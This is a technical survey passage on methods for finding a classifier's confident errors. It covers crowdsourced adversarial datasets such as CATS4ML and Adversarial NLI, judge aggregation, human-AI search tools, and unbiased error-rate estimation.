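Workers in Beat the Machine could search the whole web. Google Research's CATS4ML challenge (Crowdsourcing Adverse Test Sets for Machine Learning) instead gave people a fixed collection of photographs. The photographs came from Open Images, a public collection in which a program had assigned most of the labels and people had checked only a few.

Participants in *CATS4ML* (Aroyo, Paritosh and colleagues, 2021) could download 1.3 million images and a list of target labels, such as "muffin", "nurse" and "Thanksgiving". They could search Open Images for a label, look for pictures that seemed wrong, and submit pairs of an image and a label up to a quota. A pair scored if human raters disagreed with the machine's answer, whether it had wrongly applied the label or wrongly left it out. A picture of a bagel could therefore score twice, once because the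 machine labelled it a doughnut and once because it did not label it a bagel. Participants saw their scores only when the leaderboard updated, a delay much like the one that had hampered the first version of Beat the Machine.

Parrish, Hao and colleagues reported the results in *Is a picture of a bird a bird?* (2024). They collected 19 ratings for each pair and compared the raters' verdicts with those of six image classifiers that Google developed between 2015 and 2022. They counted a verdict as clear if at least 66% of ratings agreed.

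| Stage | Image-label pairs |
|---|---|
| Submitted by ten people | Over 14,000 |
| Valid | 13,683 |
| Left after removing duplicates | 10,668 |
| Clear verdict from the raters | 6,564 |
| At least one of the six classifiers wrong | 4,780 |
| At least three wrong | 2,147 |
| All six wrong | 710 |

At least one classifier was wrong on 73% of the clear pairs, but the average classifier was wrong on only 35% of them, or 22% of all the unique pairs. These figures count wrong answers at any confidence, so they don't show how many errors were confident.

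Raters also said why the classifiers might have failed. For 55% of the 710 pairs that all six classifiers got wrong, at least a quarter of raters chose visual similarity, such as a bat that looks like a bird. The figure was 33% for an atypical depiction and 30% for a misleading background, and one pair could have several reasons.

With only ten participants, the errors also reflect a few people's interests. "Bird" made up 26% of the pairs. Of the bird pairs with a clear verdict, 1,305 showed a bird and 43 did not, so the participants had mostly looked for birds that the machine had missed. For "chopsticks", they mostly looked for images that the machine had wrongly given that label, and 702 of the 810 clear pairs showed no chopsticks. These imbalances don't show which error is more common in the collection. A requester who needs both kinds of error for every label would have to set separate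 tasks, as Attenberg and colleagues did.

Every picture in a fixed collection is real, and exact duplicates are easy to spot, but the collection limits the search just as a pool does.

### Writing inputs against a live classifier

With text, workers can write a new input as easily as they can look for one. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, had Mechanical Turk workers do this for natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether a passage makes a statement definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. The work went as follows:

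1. A worker receives a passage and one of the three labels, and writes a statement that fits the label.
2. The classifier immediately returns a probability for each label. If it picks the wrong one, the worker explains what might have misled it. Otherwise the worker tries again, up to five times in the first round and ten times in later rounds.
3. Two other people check each apparent error, and a third breaks any tie. The researchers discard the statement if the checkers and the writer still disagree.
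4. After each round, the researchers train a stronger model on the collected data and start again.

One passage defined melee weapons as weapons for hand-to-hand combat, in contrast to ranged weapons. A worker wrote that melee weapons are good for both hand-to-hand and ranged combat. This is definitely incorrect according to the passage, but the classifier labelled it "definitely correct".

Workers earned a bonus for each error that the checkers confirmed, and the pay rose as the rounds got harder.

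| Round | Classifier | Apparent errors, as a share of statements | Confirmed errors, as a share of statements | Mean tries per passage | Mean time per confirmed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | 29.7% | 18.3% | 3.4 | 199 seconds |
| 2 | Several RoBERTa models | 16.6% | 8.1% | 6.4 | 355 seconds |
| 3 | Stronger RoBERTa models | 17.5% | 8.6% | 6.4 | 284 seconds |

These rates include failed attempts, so they are a better guide to a worker's effort than the 27% from Beat the Machine. In the second round, workers wrote about 12 statements for each confirmed error. At $15 an hour, the average writing time of 355 seconds would cost about $1.50, before any payment for checking. The confirmed rate rose slightly in the third round, which added new kinds of passage, such as news and fiction. On Wikipedia passages alone, it fell further, to 6.9%.

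In the second and third rounds, the checkers confirmed only about half of the apparent errors. Without them, a requester would have paid for about twice as many errors as the classifiers made.

*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) turned this way of working into a public website covering NLI, question answering, hate speech and sentiment (whether a text is positive, negative or neutral). The writer sees the classifier's probabilities and can inspect which words most influenced its answer. Kiela and colleagues expected crowd workers to find this harder as classifiers improved, and hoped that expert linguists would take over. They cite a question-answering project in which workers needed more time to find each valid error when the model was stronger, and other people did worse on the resulting questions. The remaining errors of a good classifier may therefore take longer to find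 and be harder for the judges to agree on.

Finding errors is only the first step in describing a failure region. Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020), in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, labelled by hand the kinds of reasoning required by each of the 3,200 examples in the Adversarial NLI development sets. This let them compare how well different models handled each kind.

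### How far the errors depend on the classifier and the workers

The accuracies in *Adversarial NLI* show how well errors found on one classifier carry over to others. Each round's test set contains only examples that the round's classifiers got wrong. Random guessing would give an accuracy of about 33%.

| Classifier and training data | Round 1 test | Round 2 test | Round 3 test | Ordinary test (MNLI) |
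|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, standard data | 0% (tested in round 1) | 28.9% | 28.8% | 86.7% |
| RoBERTa, standard data | 47.6% | 25.4% | 22.1% | 90.8% |
| RoBERTa, more data and round 1 | 68.7% | 19.3% (tested in round 2) | 22.0% | 90.9% |
| RoBERTa, more data and rounds 1 and 2 | 71.2% | 44.3% | 20.4% (tested in round 3) | 91.0% |

BERT scores 0% in the first round because examples were included only if BERT got them wrong. RoBERTa, trained on the same data, got 47.6% of these examples right, so many of BERT's errors were particular to BERT. But RoBERTa scored 90.8% on ordinary examples, which suggests that the two models also share weaknesses. In the second round, workers wrote examples to fool RoBERTa models, and BERT scored below chance on those too. Nie and colleagues conclude that the workers had found weaknesses of this whole class of models.

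Errors particular to one classifier are as useful as shared ones to someone testing only that classifier, but they bias comparisons with others. If a buyer collects errors from classifier A and then tries classifier B on them, B will nearly always do better, even if it is worse overall. The same applies to a new version of A. To compare the two fairly, the buyer would need a random sample or an equal effort to find errors in each.

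Workers' habits also affect the results, because models partly learn how particular people write. Nie and colleagues reserved some workers' examples for testing. RoBERTa without adversarial training scored about the same on these examples (31.4%) as on the whole test set (31.1%), so they were no harder. After training on all three rounds, it scored 49.7% on them and 53.7% on the whole set. The gap was five points for BERT and three for XLNet.

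The practical remedy is to vary the workers and their starting points. In the sentiment task on Dynabench, some workers wrote sentences from scratch, while others edited a sentence from a real review until the classifier got it wrong. The edited sentences used more varied language. *Dynatask* (2022), which describes later projects on the platform, mentions a team that gave its workers prompts to make their examples more natural and diverse.

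### Checking what the workers submit

Most submissions are not real errors, so even a good judge will wrongly confirm a fair number of them. Suppose that 27% of submissions are real errors and that a judge gives the right verdict 90% of the time. Out of 1,000 submissions, the judge confirms 243 of the 270 real errors and 73 of the 730 others, so 23% of the confirmed errors are false. Taking the majority verdict of three such judges lowers this to 7%, provided their mistakes are independent.

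A judge's error rate can be a misleading measure of their quality. Ipeirotis gives an example in which 85% of websites are suitable for everyone and 15% are pornographic. A lazy judge who labels every site "suitable" is wrong 15% of the time. An honest judge who mislabels a fifth of each kind is wrong 20% of the time. But the lazy judge's labels carry no information, whereas a "pornographic" label from the honest judge raises the probability that a site is pornographic from 15% to 41%.

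Ipeirotis therefore recommends estimating how often each judge mistakes one category for another. The method, which Dawid and Skene published in 1979, starts with the majority label for each item and estimates each judge's error rates against those labels. It then recalculates the labels, giving more weight to the better judges, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing. The method requires several judgements per item, at least for a sample.

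Raters sometimes disagree for reasons other than carelessness. In CATS4ML, the raters reached no clear verdict on 38.5% of the unique pairs. When raters were asked whether one drawing showed a bird, 67% of the American ratings were "yes", 60% of the Canadian ratings were "no", and all the Indian ratings were "unsure". A requester who had asked raters in only one country might have counted the drawing as a clear case.

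The wording of the question matters too. Parrish and colleagues first asked raters whether a label applied to a picture. For 8,326 of the harder picture-label pairs, they then showed a second group of raters a machine's answer and asked whether it was right. The verdict changed for 35.8% of these pairs, though nearly always to or from "ambiguous" rather than between "yes" and "no". Some of the changes may be due to the raters rather than the wording, since the second group included no Canadians. It is still safer to ask judges about the input without showing them the classifier's answer.

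CATS4ML used more than 300,000 judgements, or about 65 for every pair that at least one classifier clearly got wrong. It collected that many because its aim was to study disagreement, and an ordinary search can use far fewer. One way to do this is to ask two judges first and a third only if they disagree, as in *Adversarial NLI*.

### A checklist for a task today

- **Pay for the errors that matter.** Give each kind of error its own task, show the prediction immediately, and make the bonus depend on confidence. Check that honest workers can earn a fair wage, including the time they spend on failed attempts. *When Incentives Backfire, Data Stops Being Human* (2025) argues that platforms built for speed and scale wear down people's own motivation, and that money alone will not sustain quality. Clear feedback and varied work may help, but a contest can also leave the search to a handful of enthusiasts,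 as in CATS4ML, where only ten people submitted anything.

- **Keep finders and judges apart.** A finder who can also confirm errors has an obvious reason to do so. Recruiting the judges elsewhere makes it harder for the two to cooperate. *Incentivizing an Unknown Crowd* (2021) notes that if all the workers collude, no method can provably detect it. A few items with known answers, labelled by someone the requester trusts, give a check from outside the crowd.

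- **Decide beforehand what a disputed label is worth.** If disputed submissions earn the full bonus, workers will look for ambiguous inputs, and if they earn nothing, honest workers bear the risk. Paying for the attempt but not for an error is a reasonable compromise. Judges should be able to answer "unsure". Shah, Zhou and Peres (2015), in *Approval Voting and Incentives in Crowdsourcing*, go further and let them select every answer that might be right, because forcing a single choice hides what they partly know. For hate speech, the judges should include people from the groups that the classifier's mistakes affect. Parrish and colleagues recommend this for labelling in general.

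- **Pay less for repeated finds.** About 22% of the valid submissions to CATS4ML were exact duplicates, which a program can reject. Near-copies are harder to price, because they still have some value but less with each one. Ipeirotis suggested paying the most for confident errors that nobody could have predicted from earlier finds, and a medium reward for those that somebody could. He also planned to search the web for pages similar to each error, so that common problems would earn more than rare ones.

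- **Limit the harm to workers.** People who search for hate speech see many more hateful pages than they submit. They need a warning before they accept the task, a way to stop without losing what they have earned, and limits on how long they do it. The instructions should also rule out material that is illegal to view. For the hate-speech task on Dynabench, Kiela and colleagues hired analysts instead of using crowd workers, and gave them training, support and regular feedback. Their reason was the complexity of online hate, but the arrangement also makes it easier to look after people.

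- **Expect workers to use AI tools.** Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers about collecting written answers from crowd workers. Of these, 44% had noticed the use of language models in their data. Most of them had expected it, but half were unsure what precautions to take. The usual signs were a distinctive style and unusually fast completion. The true figure may be higher, since researchers can report only what they noticed.

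AI use matters less for finders than for judges. If a finder's language model writes a valid input that the classifier gets wrong, the error is still real. The main loss is variety, because many workers may submit the same model's ideas, which the requester could have generated more cheaply. But if a judge asks a language model for the correct label and the model shares the classifier's weakness, it will give the same wrong label, and the requester will discard a real error.

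Judges are also probably more tempted to use a language model. *Are Large Language Models the future crowd workers of Linguistics?* (2025) cites several studies in which language models matched or outperformed crowd workers, mostly on labelling tasks. One precaution is to include a few inputs that people find easy but popular language models are known to get wrong. A judge who repeatedly gives the models' answers on these is probably using one.

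## Combining people with algorithms and language models

Workers who write inputs to fool a classifier make many failed attempts, partly because they have to guess where it is weak. An algorithm can help them guess by running the classifier on 100,000 inputs and picking out the words or shapes that go with confident predictions. It can't return an input that is missing from the pool, but a person can think of one, such as a sarcastic review or a picture of a dog in a harness. However, people get tired, cost more than queries and often repeat one another.

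Attenberg and colleagues let their workers decide where on the web to look. Later designs use a program for the wide search and people for what the program can't do. They differ mainly in whether people supply an example, a pattern, an explanation or just a verdict.

### Examples that break a rule

Vandenhof and Law (2019), in *Contradict the Machine*, ask for examples. Their method, which *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* also describes, works as follows:

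1. Query the classifier on the pool and separate the confident predictions of the critical class from all the others.
2. Fit a decision tree that reproduces this separation from features people can read, such as whether a word appears. Turn the tree into short rules, so that each input fits at most one.
3. Choose a rule and show a worker a random confident prediction that fits it.
4. If the prediction is wrong, the worker says so and the search has found an error. If it is right, the worker edits the input so that its true label changes but it still fits the rule. A worker who can't manage this rejects the input.
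5. Query the classifier on the edited input. If it still assigns the critical class with a confidence above the threshold, the edited input is a high-confidence error.

Suppose the critical class is "positive" and the rule covers film reviews that contain "best" but not "bad". The classifier is a logistic regression on single words, as in the experiments. It adds 1.5 to its score for "best", subtracts 1.8 for "dull" and ignores the other words below. It converts the score s into a confidence of 1/(1 + e^(−s)).

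| Review | True label | Score | Confidence in "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best film of the year | Positive | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| Even the best actors can't save this dull film | Negative | −0.3 | 0.43 |
| The best part was the closing credits | Negative | 1.5 | 0.82 |

The first review comes from the pool, and the worker writes the other two. Both of the worker's reviews contradict the rule, but the classifier mislabels only the one that mentions the closing credits. The rule doesn't cover the word "dull" because it is a simplified copy of the classifier, so a worker can contradict the rule without finding an error.

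Vandenhof and Law tried this on Mechanical Turk with film reviews, food reviews and text messages that might be spam. Each error found earned one point, minus a fixed deduction for whatever the worker did. The method scored 67.5%, 32.1% and 68.5% more than bandit search, respectively. Leaving out the rules made the method much worse except on film reviews, where the rules imitated the classifier poorly, with a precision of only 60.7%. A bandit algorithm chose which rule to show next, but choosing at random worked about as well.

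The margin over bandit search is hard to interpret. When bandit search picks an example the classifier gets right, the label finds no failure, whereas here the worker can edit the example to try to produce one. Editing takes longer than labelling, so the comparison depends on how much time each takes, which the paper doesn't report. The failures were also partly artificial, because the researchers had removed a cluster of similar examples from the training data.

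The method needs only predictions, confidences and a pool of examples, so an outsider can use it. It works best on text, where words can serve directly as features and anyone can edit an input. It also assumes that workers know the true label, even of examples they have just written, so it still needs a separate judge to check the labels.

### Patterns that lead to more errors

Each example a worker finds is a single error, and the unlabelled pool may contain many more like it. *Towards Hybrid Human-AI Workflows for Unknown Unknown Detection* (Liu, Guerra and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to search for them. Workers look for patterns in known errors, and their labels are used to train a second classifier that scans the pool for more.

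Even a mediocre second classifier can greatly reduce the number of pictures the oracle has to check. Suppose 100 of 10,000 confident "cat" predictions are white dogs. The second classifier flags 90 of them, along with 495 (5%) of the other 9,900 pictures. Since 90 of the 585 flagged pictures are errors, the oracle checks about 6.5 pictures per error, instead of 100 without the second classifier.

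However, the second classifier may have to solve the same problem the first one failed at. To flag white dogs among pictures labelled "cat", it has to tell them from white cats. "Animal in the snow" is easier to learn, but the first classifier may get most such pictures right. Cabrera, Druck and colleagues (2021) note in *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports* that the method needs a model for whatever concept the workers name, and Liu and colleagues themselves found that such a model was often hard to get.

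Sharifi Noorian, Qiu and colleagues (2022), in *What Should You Know?*, look for more specific patterns, namely objects that the classifier overlooked or relied on wrongly. In one example, a model confidently labelled a kitchen "conference room". Workers first list what a person would need to see to recognise the room, such as the microwave, oven, counter and sink. In a second task, workers name the objects in the parts of the picture that most influenced the model, here a chair and the ceiling. Comparing the two lists gives a readable description of the failure: the model misses ovens in kitchens and calls the rooms conference rooms.

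To limit the work, a program groups the pool by appearance and content, and people examine one representative picture from each group. If the model got that picture wrong, its other confident predictions in the group become suspect. A program also lists the objects for the first task, but it identifies only 33% of objects correctly, so workers begin by correcting the list. The researchers report a 31% improvement over earlier methods in detecting high-confidence errors, and they found two to three errors per annotated picture.

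As built, this requires gradients from inside the model to find the influential parts. The researchers say another explanation method could replace the gradient-based one. LIME, which Bennette and colleagues used on their dog photographs, needs only queries, though many for each picture.

### Failure reports

Users of a classifier may notice that it has failed but not know why. Cabrera and colleagues collect failure reports, sentences in which people describe how or why a model went wrong on a particular input. Their program, Deblinder, helps a developer turn these reports into hypotheses about the model's failures.

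They tried it on a model that detects eyeglasses in portraits with over 99% accuracy. Workers on Mechanical Turk each saw three portraits that the model had got wrong and wrote a one-sentence report on the likely reason for each error. Each worker earned $1 for about five minutes' work, so the 163 reports cost roughly $54. For a second model, which writes captions for pictures of animals, 55 reports described what was wrong with the captions. For instance, many captions for pictures of standing dogs mentioned a frisbee that wasn't there.

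Deblinder extracts common phrases from the reports and places those with similar meanings close together on a map, so "frames" appears near "rims" and "hat" near "helmet". More frequent phrases appear larger. A developer who clicks on a phrase sees the reports it came from and their pictures, and can group them under a hypothesis such as "the model misses glasses with thin or clear rims".

A popular explanation can still be wrong, because the reports describe only errors. Suppose the model misses the glasses in 100 of 1,000 portraits, and 60 of the 100 error reports give clear frames as the cause. The table shows two cases that would produce the same reports.

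| Clear frames among the 900 correct portraits | Error rate with clear frames | Error rate with other frames |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 60 of 105, or 57% | 40 of 895, or 4% |
| 540 | 60 of 600, or 10% | 40 of 400, or 10% |

In the second case, clear frames are common and unrelated to the errors. Deblinder therefore lets the developer run two tests that only require querying the model. The developer can search the web for new portraits with clear frames and record how often the model is right. The developer can also darken the frames in a misclassified portrait and see whether the prediction changes, which helps separate the effect of the frames from that of, say, how the person wore them.

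Eight doctoral students and two developers, all with at least three years' experience of machine learning, each tried Deblinder for up to an hour. Seven suspected that thin, clear or missing rims caused the classifier's errors, five suspected dark or tinted lenses, and four suspected something covering the eyes. This agreement shows that the map highlights the most common explanations in the reports, but those explanations could still be wrong. One participant did not at first realise that all the reports came from wrong predictions, a misunderstanding that would make the tests seem unnecessary.

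Cabrera and colleagues tested the explanations indirectly by retraining the model. To the training data they added either 673 pictures that matched the most common hypotheses or 644 ordinary pictures of people with and without glasses. The matching pictures helped more at almost every training set size, which suggests the participants had found real gaps in the training data. Measuring the original model's error rate on new portraits with clear frames would have tested the hypothesis more directly.

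In the crowdsourced version, workers explain errors but don't find them, so someone has to supply labelled ones. In a deployed system, users can find them. Cabrera and colleagues imagine a passport booth that invites travellers to say when it has misjudged whether they are wearing glasses. This works only if the people affected see and understand both the input and the answer. It would not help with the advertisers' hate-speech filter, for example.

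### Human descriptions against machine features

Han, Dong and Demartini's *Iterative Human-in-the-Loop Discovery of Unknown Unknowns in Image Datasets* checks whether a classifier treats the same pictures as similar that people do. People describe every picture in the test set, and a program turns the nouns in their descriptions into features. For each confident prediction, the program lists the 100 most similar pictures based on the descriptions and the 100 most similar based on the classifier's features. If the lists have little in common, the prediction is suspicious.

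The classifier was trained on pictures of birds, zebras and trains, but the test set also contained aeroplanes, giraffes and clocks. It labelled one aeroplane "bird" with confidence 0.999. The classifier's features might place such a picture among birds in the sky, while the descriptions would place it among aeroplanes, so the picture's two lists would differ.

When selecting 100 or more pictures, this method found more high-confidence errors than bandit search or greedy coverage search. But after each round of 100, the researchers added the selected pictures to the training set and retrained the classifier. In the first round, 51% of its predictions were errors on the three missing classes. In the version that added only pictures from those classes, this fell to 9% by the ninth round. Later rounds therefore searched a different, much better classifier. Someone who can only query the classifier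 can't retrain it, so they could run at most the first round, and they would also need a substitute for the classifier's features.

The descriptions are a larger problem. The researchers simulated the crowd with captions that five people had already written for each picture, so they counted the pictures selected but not the cost of describing all 1,000 in the test set. A description such as "an aeroplane in the sky" also reveals the true label, and Han and colleagues use the most frequent noun as the label when they retrain. Anyone who had paid for such descriptions could find failures by comparing that noun with the classifier's answer, and would hardly need the two lists.

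### A program that proposes and a person who steers

People can judge a proposed example faster than they can invent one. Ribeiro and Lundberg built AdaTest (2022) around this. The user begins with a topic and a few test sentences, and a language model, GPT-3 in their case, writes many more in the same style. AdaTest queries the classifier on them and lists the most likely failures first. The user keeps the real failures, throws out invalid or irrelevant sentences and sorts the rest into topics. The language model then uses the kept failures as examples when it writes the next batch.

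AdaTest resembles evolutionary search, except that a language model generates the variations and a person judges them. Ribeiro and Lundberg reported that, in tests on eight tasks, AdaTest made people five to ten times as effective at finding bugs as the methods then in use.

AdaVision, by Gao and colleagues (2023), does the same for images but retrieves them instead of generating them. The user describes a group of images, and CLIP finds matches in a collection of more than five billion images from the web. The user marks some of the classifier's answers as right or wrong, and AdaVision then retrieves images closer to the failures. When a group yields nothing new, GPT-3 generates other descriptions. Gao and colleagues reported that the groups users found had failure rates two to three times as high as those found by automatically clustering errors.

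Both tools need only query access to the classifier, and both rely on the user to judge what the program shows them. A tired user may simply follow the program's suggestions. Users can make the search less dependent on what the language model generates by occasionally entering a topic of their own.

A program can also propose inputs without querying the classifier. In *Perspective* (Sharifi Noorian, Qiu and colleagues, 2023), a program picks unusual pictures from an unlabelled pool, and workers rate how atypical each one is on a seven-point scale. A worker who sees only one picture may mistake a common scene for a rare one, or the reverse, so the screen also shows typical and randomly selected pictures of the class, along with similar-looking pictures that may belong to other classes.

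The researchers used annotations of 10,000 images to derive 20 kinds of atypicality, such as unusual objects, hidden objects, bad lighting and odd viewpoints. Unusual content was the largest category. The atypical pictures were difficult for commercial image classifiers, and one collection can be used to test any number of classifiers. However, a classifier doesn't necessarily get an atypical picture wrong, and because the pictures are chosen without using the classifier, the selection can't focus on its particular weaknesses.

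### People and a language model at the same task

If a language model can propose examples, it might also replace the workers who write them. In *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data*, Lippmann, Spaan and Yang (2024) asked both GPT-3.5 and 168 people to explain high-confidence errors made by a smaller model and to write new examples based on their explanations. Both also guessed at a different cause that might produce other errors, and wrote examples of it.

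Most of the errors came from small automatic edits. One film review complained about the director's "haphazard" use of stock footage. A program changed the word to "thoughtless", and the classifier got the review wrong. A worker suggested that "haphazard" can be intentional while "thoughtless" implies unwillingness, and wrote a new negative review based on that distinction. When asked for another possible cause, the worker proposed swaps such as "evil" for "bad" and wrote a review that called a film's computer effects "straight up evil".

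The researchers then retrained the smaller models, BERT and Llama 2, with the new examples and counted the high-confidence errors that remained on altered test inputs. As a baseline, they retrained the models on known errors with corrected labels. The table gives the average reduction in errors for each task, calculated from their counts for two models and two ways of altering the text.

| Task | Known errors relabelled | Examples written by people | Examples written by GPT-3.5 |
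|---|---|---|---|
| Do two sentences mean the same? | 6% | 44% | 28% |
| Is a film review positive? | 8% | 19% | 24% |
| Does a sentence answer a question? | 10% | 3% | 19% |

People were less consistent than GPT-3.5 and did best on the first task. On the last task, a form of natural language inference, their examples helped less than relabelling, and in one test they increased the number of errors by 5%. Lippmann and colleagues read the answers and found that several participants had not fully understood the task.

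The overall averages in the paper are 22% for GPT-3.5 and 16% for people. These pool the errors from all the tests, so the tasks with the most errors count most. If each test counts equally, the averages are nearly equal, at 23% for GPT-3.5 and 22% for people. GPT-3.5 was much cheaper, costing $46 compared with $1,072 for people paid $12 an hour to produce an equivalent number of explanations and examples.

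The researchers measured whether the new examples improved a retrained model, not how many failures each side found. An example can improve the retrained model even if the original model classified it correctly. Whoever wrote a new example also labelled it, and no separate judge checked it. Automatic filters removed only texts that were very short or unlike the training data. The researchers did inspect by hand 100 of the automatically edited inputs that served as starting points for the new examples, and found that none had changed its true label.

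A few wrong labels among many examples may do little harm in retraining, but in a search each one is a false alarm. One of GPT-3.5's examples describes a hypocritical hero whose betrayals drive the plot, and adds that some viewers may excuse him. It is hard to tell whether the reviewer liked the film.

Newer models would probably write better examples than GPT-3.5, and the people in the study might have done better with clearer instructions. The ranking on each task could change in either direction, but the difference in cost is large enough that it would probably remain.

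### Which designs work from outside

Someone who can only query the classifier can use most of these designs, but not all of them as published.

| Design | What people supply | What it needs besides queries |
|---|---|---|
| Vandenhof and Law | Examples that break a rule | A pool with readable features |
| Liu and colleagues | Patterns in known errors | A pool and some confirmed errors |
| *What Should You Know?* | Objects that matter, and objects the model used | The model's gradients, or a substitute |
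| Cabrera and colleagues | Explanations of errors | Confirmed errors, or users who report them |
| Han and colleagues | Descriptions of every picture | The classifier's features, and retraining |
| AdaTest | Topics and verdicts | A language model |
| AdaVision | Topics and verdicts | CLIP and a large image collection |
| Lippmann and colleagues | Explanations and new examples | Training data, labelled errors, and retraining |

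An outsider can still use part of the last design, because generating the explanations and new examples requires only some confirmed errors to start from. The outsider can then query the classifier on the new examples, instead of retraining on them, and send the apparent failures to a judge. That study did not measure how well this would work.

### When the helper has the same blind spot

Language models now do several of these jobs at once. In the search of Wikipedia by Song and colleagues (2025), one model wrote the questions and supplied the answers, and in *Evaluation-as-Search* (2026), models also judged the answers. This reduces the work people have to do, but a model that shares the classifier's blind spot may not produce an input that reveals the failure, or may judge the classifier's wrong output to be correct.

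Lippmann and colleagues give an example of the first problem. An automatic edit changed the date "June 15" to "John 15", and one worker noticed that the result looked like a Bible reference. GPT-3.5 did not detect this, so it could not have written more examples of the same kind.

The second problem is harder to notice, because a language model can be an accurate oracle overall and a poor one on the inputs the classifier gets wrong. Suppose 100 of a classifier's 1,000 confident predictions are wrong. A language model labels all 1,000 inputs, giving the same wrong label as the classifier on 60 of the 100 errors and mislabeling 10 of the other 900 inputs. Its accuracy is 93%, but it reveals only 40 of the errors. A model with the same accuracy that made its mistakes independently of the classifier would reveal about 93.

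Experiments described in earlier sections show that classifiers' errors overlap. In CATS4ML, all six classifiers were wrong on 710 of the pairs with a clear verdict. If each had made the same number of errors independently of the others, all six would have been wrong on only about 12. In *Adversarial NLI* and the study by Wiles and colleagues, a second model was also often wrong on inputs that the first had misclassified.

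Some of this overlap exists because certain inputs are difficult for any model, and the CATS4ML participants had looked for pictures that a machine had mislabelled. But a search for failures also collects such inputs, so the same overlap affects its oracle. All these classifiers date from 2022 or earlier, and the six in CATS4ML came from one company. The figures show that independence is a bad assumption, but we can't use them to predict the overlap between a particular classifier and a current language model.

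A language model's mistakes matter less if it has information that the classifier lacks. In the Wikipedia search, the model writing the questions could take the answers from a paragraph, which probably explains why those answers were so reliable. A language model that reads a photograph's reliable caption has a similar advantage, but one that looks at the same pixels as the classifier does not.

*Evaluation-as-Search* checked its judges with a model from another developer. This guards against weaknesses peculiar to one model family, but it can't reveal a mistake that both families make. *FuzzingRL* (2026) uses a model to write the questions and people to judge the answers, which avoids this problem for every question the people see.

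Using a language model to group errors is safer than using it to label them. When the true labels are already known, as in Zhang and colleagues' study of online comments, a grouping mistake puts a classifier's error in the wrong group but doesn't change whether it counts as an error.

Before trusting a model as an oracle, a user can measure the overlap between its errors and the classifier's. The user takes high-confidence errors that people found and confirmed, asks the model to label them without showing it the classifier's answers, and counts how often it repeats the classifier's mistake. If it does so on 5 of 50 errors, the rate is 10%, with a 95% interval from about 3% to 22%. The errors must not come from a search that used the same model as the oracle, because that search would have dropped any errors the model failed to recognise.

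People can also check the language model's work during the search. In the example above, a person checks the 50 inputs on which the language model disagrees with the classifier and finds 40 errors. This high yield doesn't show that another 60 errors were missed among the 950 inputs on which the two agree. A random sample of 100 of those 950 would contain about six errors on average, and almost certainly at least one.

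## Choosing a method, splitting the budget and deciding when to stop

No method finds every kind of failure, so most users will combine two or three and divide their labels between them. The table compares the options.

| Method | Access and data | What it spends | What it finds | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | A pool | Labels | Common failures, in proportion to how often they occur | Rare failures |
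| Least-confident-first | A pool and confidences | Labels | Errors just above the threshold | Errors at much higher confidence |
| Bandit, greedy or regression search | A pool, confidences and informative features | Labels | Errors that share features | Scattered errors, and anything absent from the pool |
| Adversarial distance | A pool and confidences, for images or numerical data | Very many model queries, then a few labels | Confident errors that a small change would flip | Confident errors that are hard to flip |
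| Generated inputs | A generator or editing program, usually confidences | Model queries and computation, plus labels to remove invalid inputs | Rare combinations that the pool lacks | Whatever the generator can't produce or nobody thought to list |
| Coverage or diversity | Features of the inputs, or the network's internals for neuron coverage | Computation, then labels | Kinds of input that nobody has tested | Failures among inputs that look already covered |
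| Crowd task | A way for workers to query the classifier | Workers' time and pay, plus labels from judges | Failures that people can imagine or recognise | Failures that people wouldn't think to try |
| People with an algorithm or language model | A pool or a language model, often some known errors | Workers' or the user's time, plus labels | More errors like the known ones, with a readable description | Blind spots that the helper shares with the classifier |

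The user's access to the classifier and to data often determines the method. If the classifier returns only a label, random sampling and crowd tasks still work. If the seller charges for each query, adversarial distance and generated inputs may cost more in queries than they save in labelling. A user without a pool of inputs has to start with a crowd task or a generator.

The best available method depends on how much the user already knows. A crowd task or a ranking by adversarial distance can supply the first errors, and a bandit, greedy or regression search can then learn from them. Some labels should always go to a random sample, because the other methods don't normally measure how often the classifier is wrong.

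### Why the errors from a search do not give an error rate

Suppose a search has learned to flag 1,000 of a pool of 10,000 predictions as suspicious. The classifier is wrong on 20% of the flagged predictions and 2% of the other 9,000, which makes 380 errors, or 3.8% of the pool. Labeling 200 of the flagged predictions would reveal about 40 errors, but that 20% error rate applies only to the flagged group.

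A separate random sample avoids this problem. Its error rate is an unbiased estimate of the pool's error rate, meaning that it is right on average over many samples. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the estimate applies to ordinary use only if the pool is a random sample of the inputs the classifier will receive. A pool of comments that users have complained about would not qualify.

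The user can also correct for the way the search chose its inputs. Suppose the search labels 100 predictions at random from each group and finds 20 errors in the suspicious group and two in the other. The raw error rate is 22 out of 200, or 11%. But each label in the suspicious group stands for 10 predictions, and each label in the other group stands for 90. The estimated total is therefore 20 × 10 + 2 × 90 = 380 errors, which is correct. A plain random sample of 200 would be about as precise, with a standard error of 1.4 percentage points instead of 1.3, but it would find only about eight errors instead of 22.

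Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, apply the same idea to searches that choose one input at a time and learn from each answer. If the pool has N inputs and the search labels M of them, the error rate is the average of v × (1 if the prediction was wrong, otherwise 0), where the weight of the m-th label is

v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1) × q) − 1)

and q is the probability with which the search chose that input. If every remaining input was equally likely, q = 1/(N − m + 1) and the weight is 1. With N = 10,000 and M = 200, a first input chosen with ten times that probability has a weight of 0.12, and one chosen with a tenth of it has a weight of 9.8.

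This works only if every input had some chance of selection. Greedy search and least-confident-first always take the top-ranked input, so every other input has zero probability of selection, and weighting can't correct for that. To use the weights, the search has to draw its next input at random. Kossen and colleagues recommend making the probabilities proportional to each input's estimated chance of error, which favours much the same inputs as a guided search would. They advise against relying on the classifier alone for these estimates, because there would then be no other prediction to compare with the classifier's. A surrogate model trained on the oracle's labels can provide that comparison.

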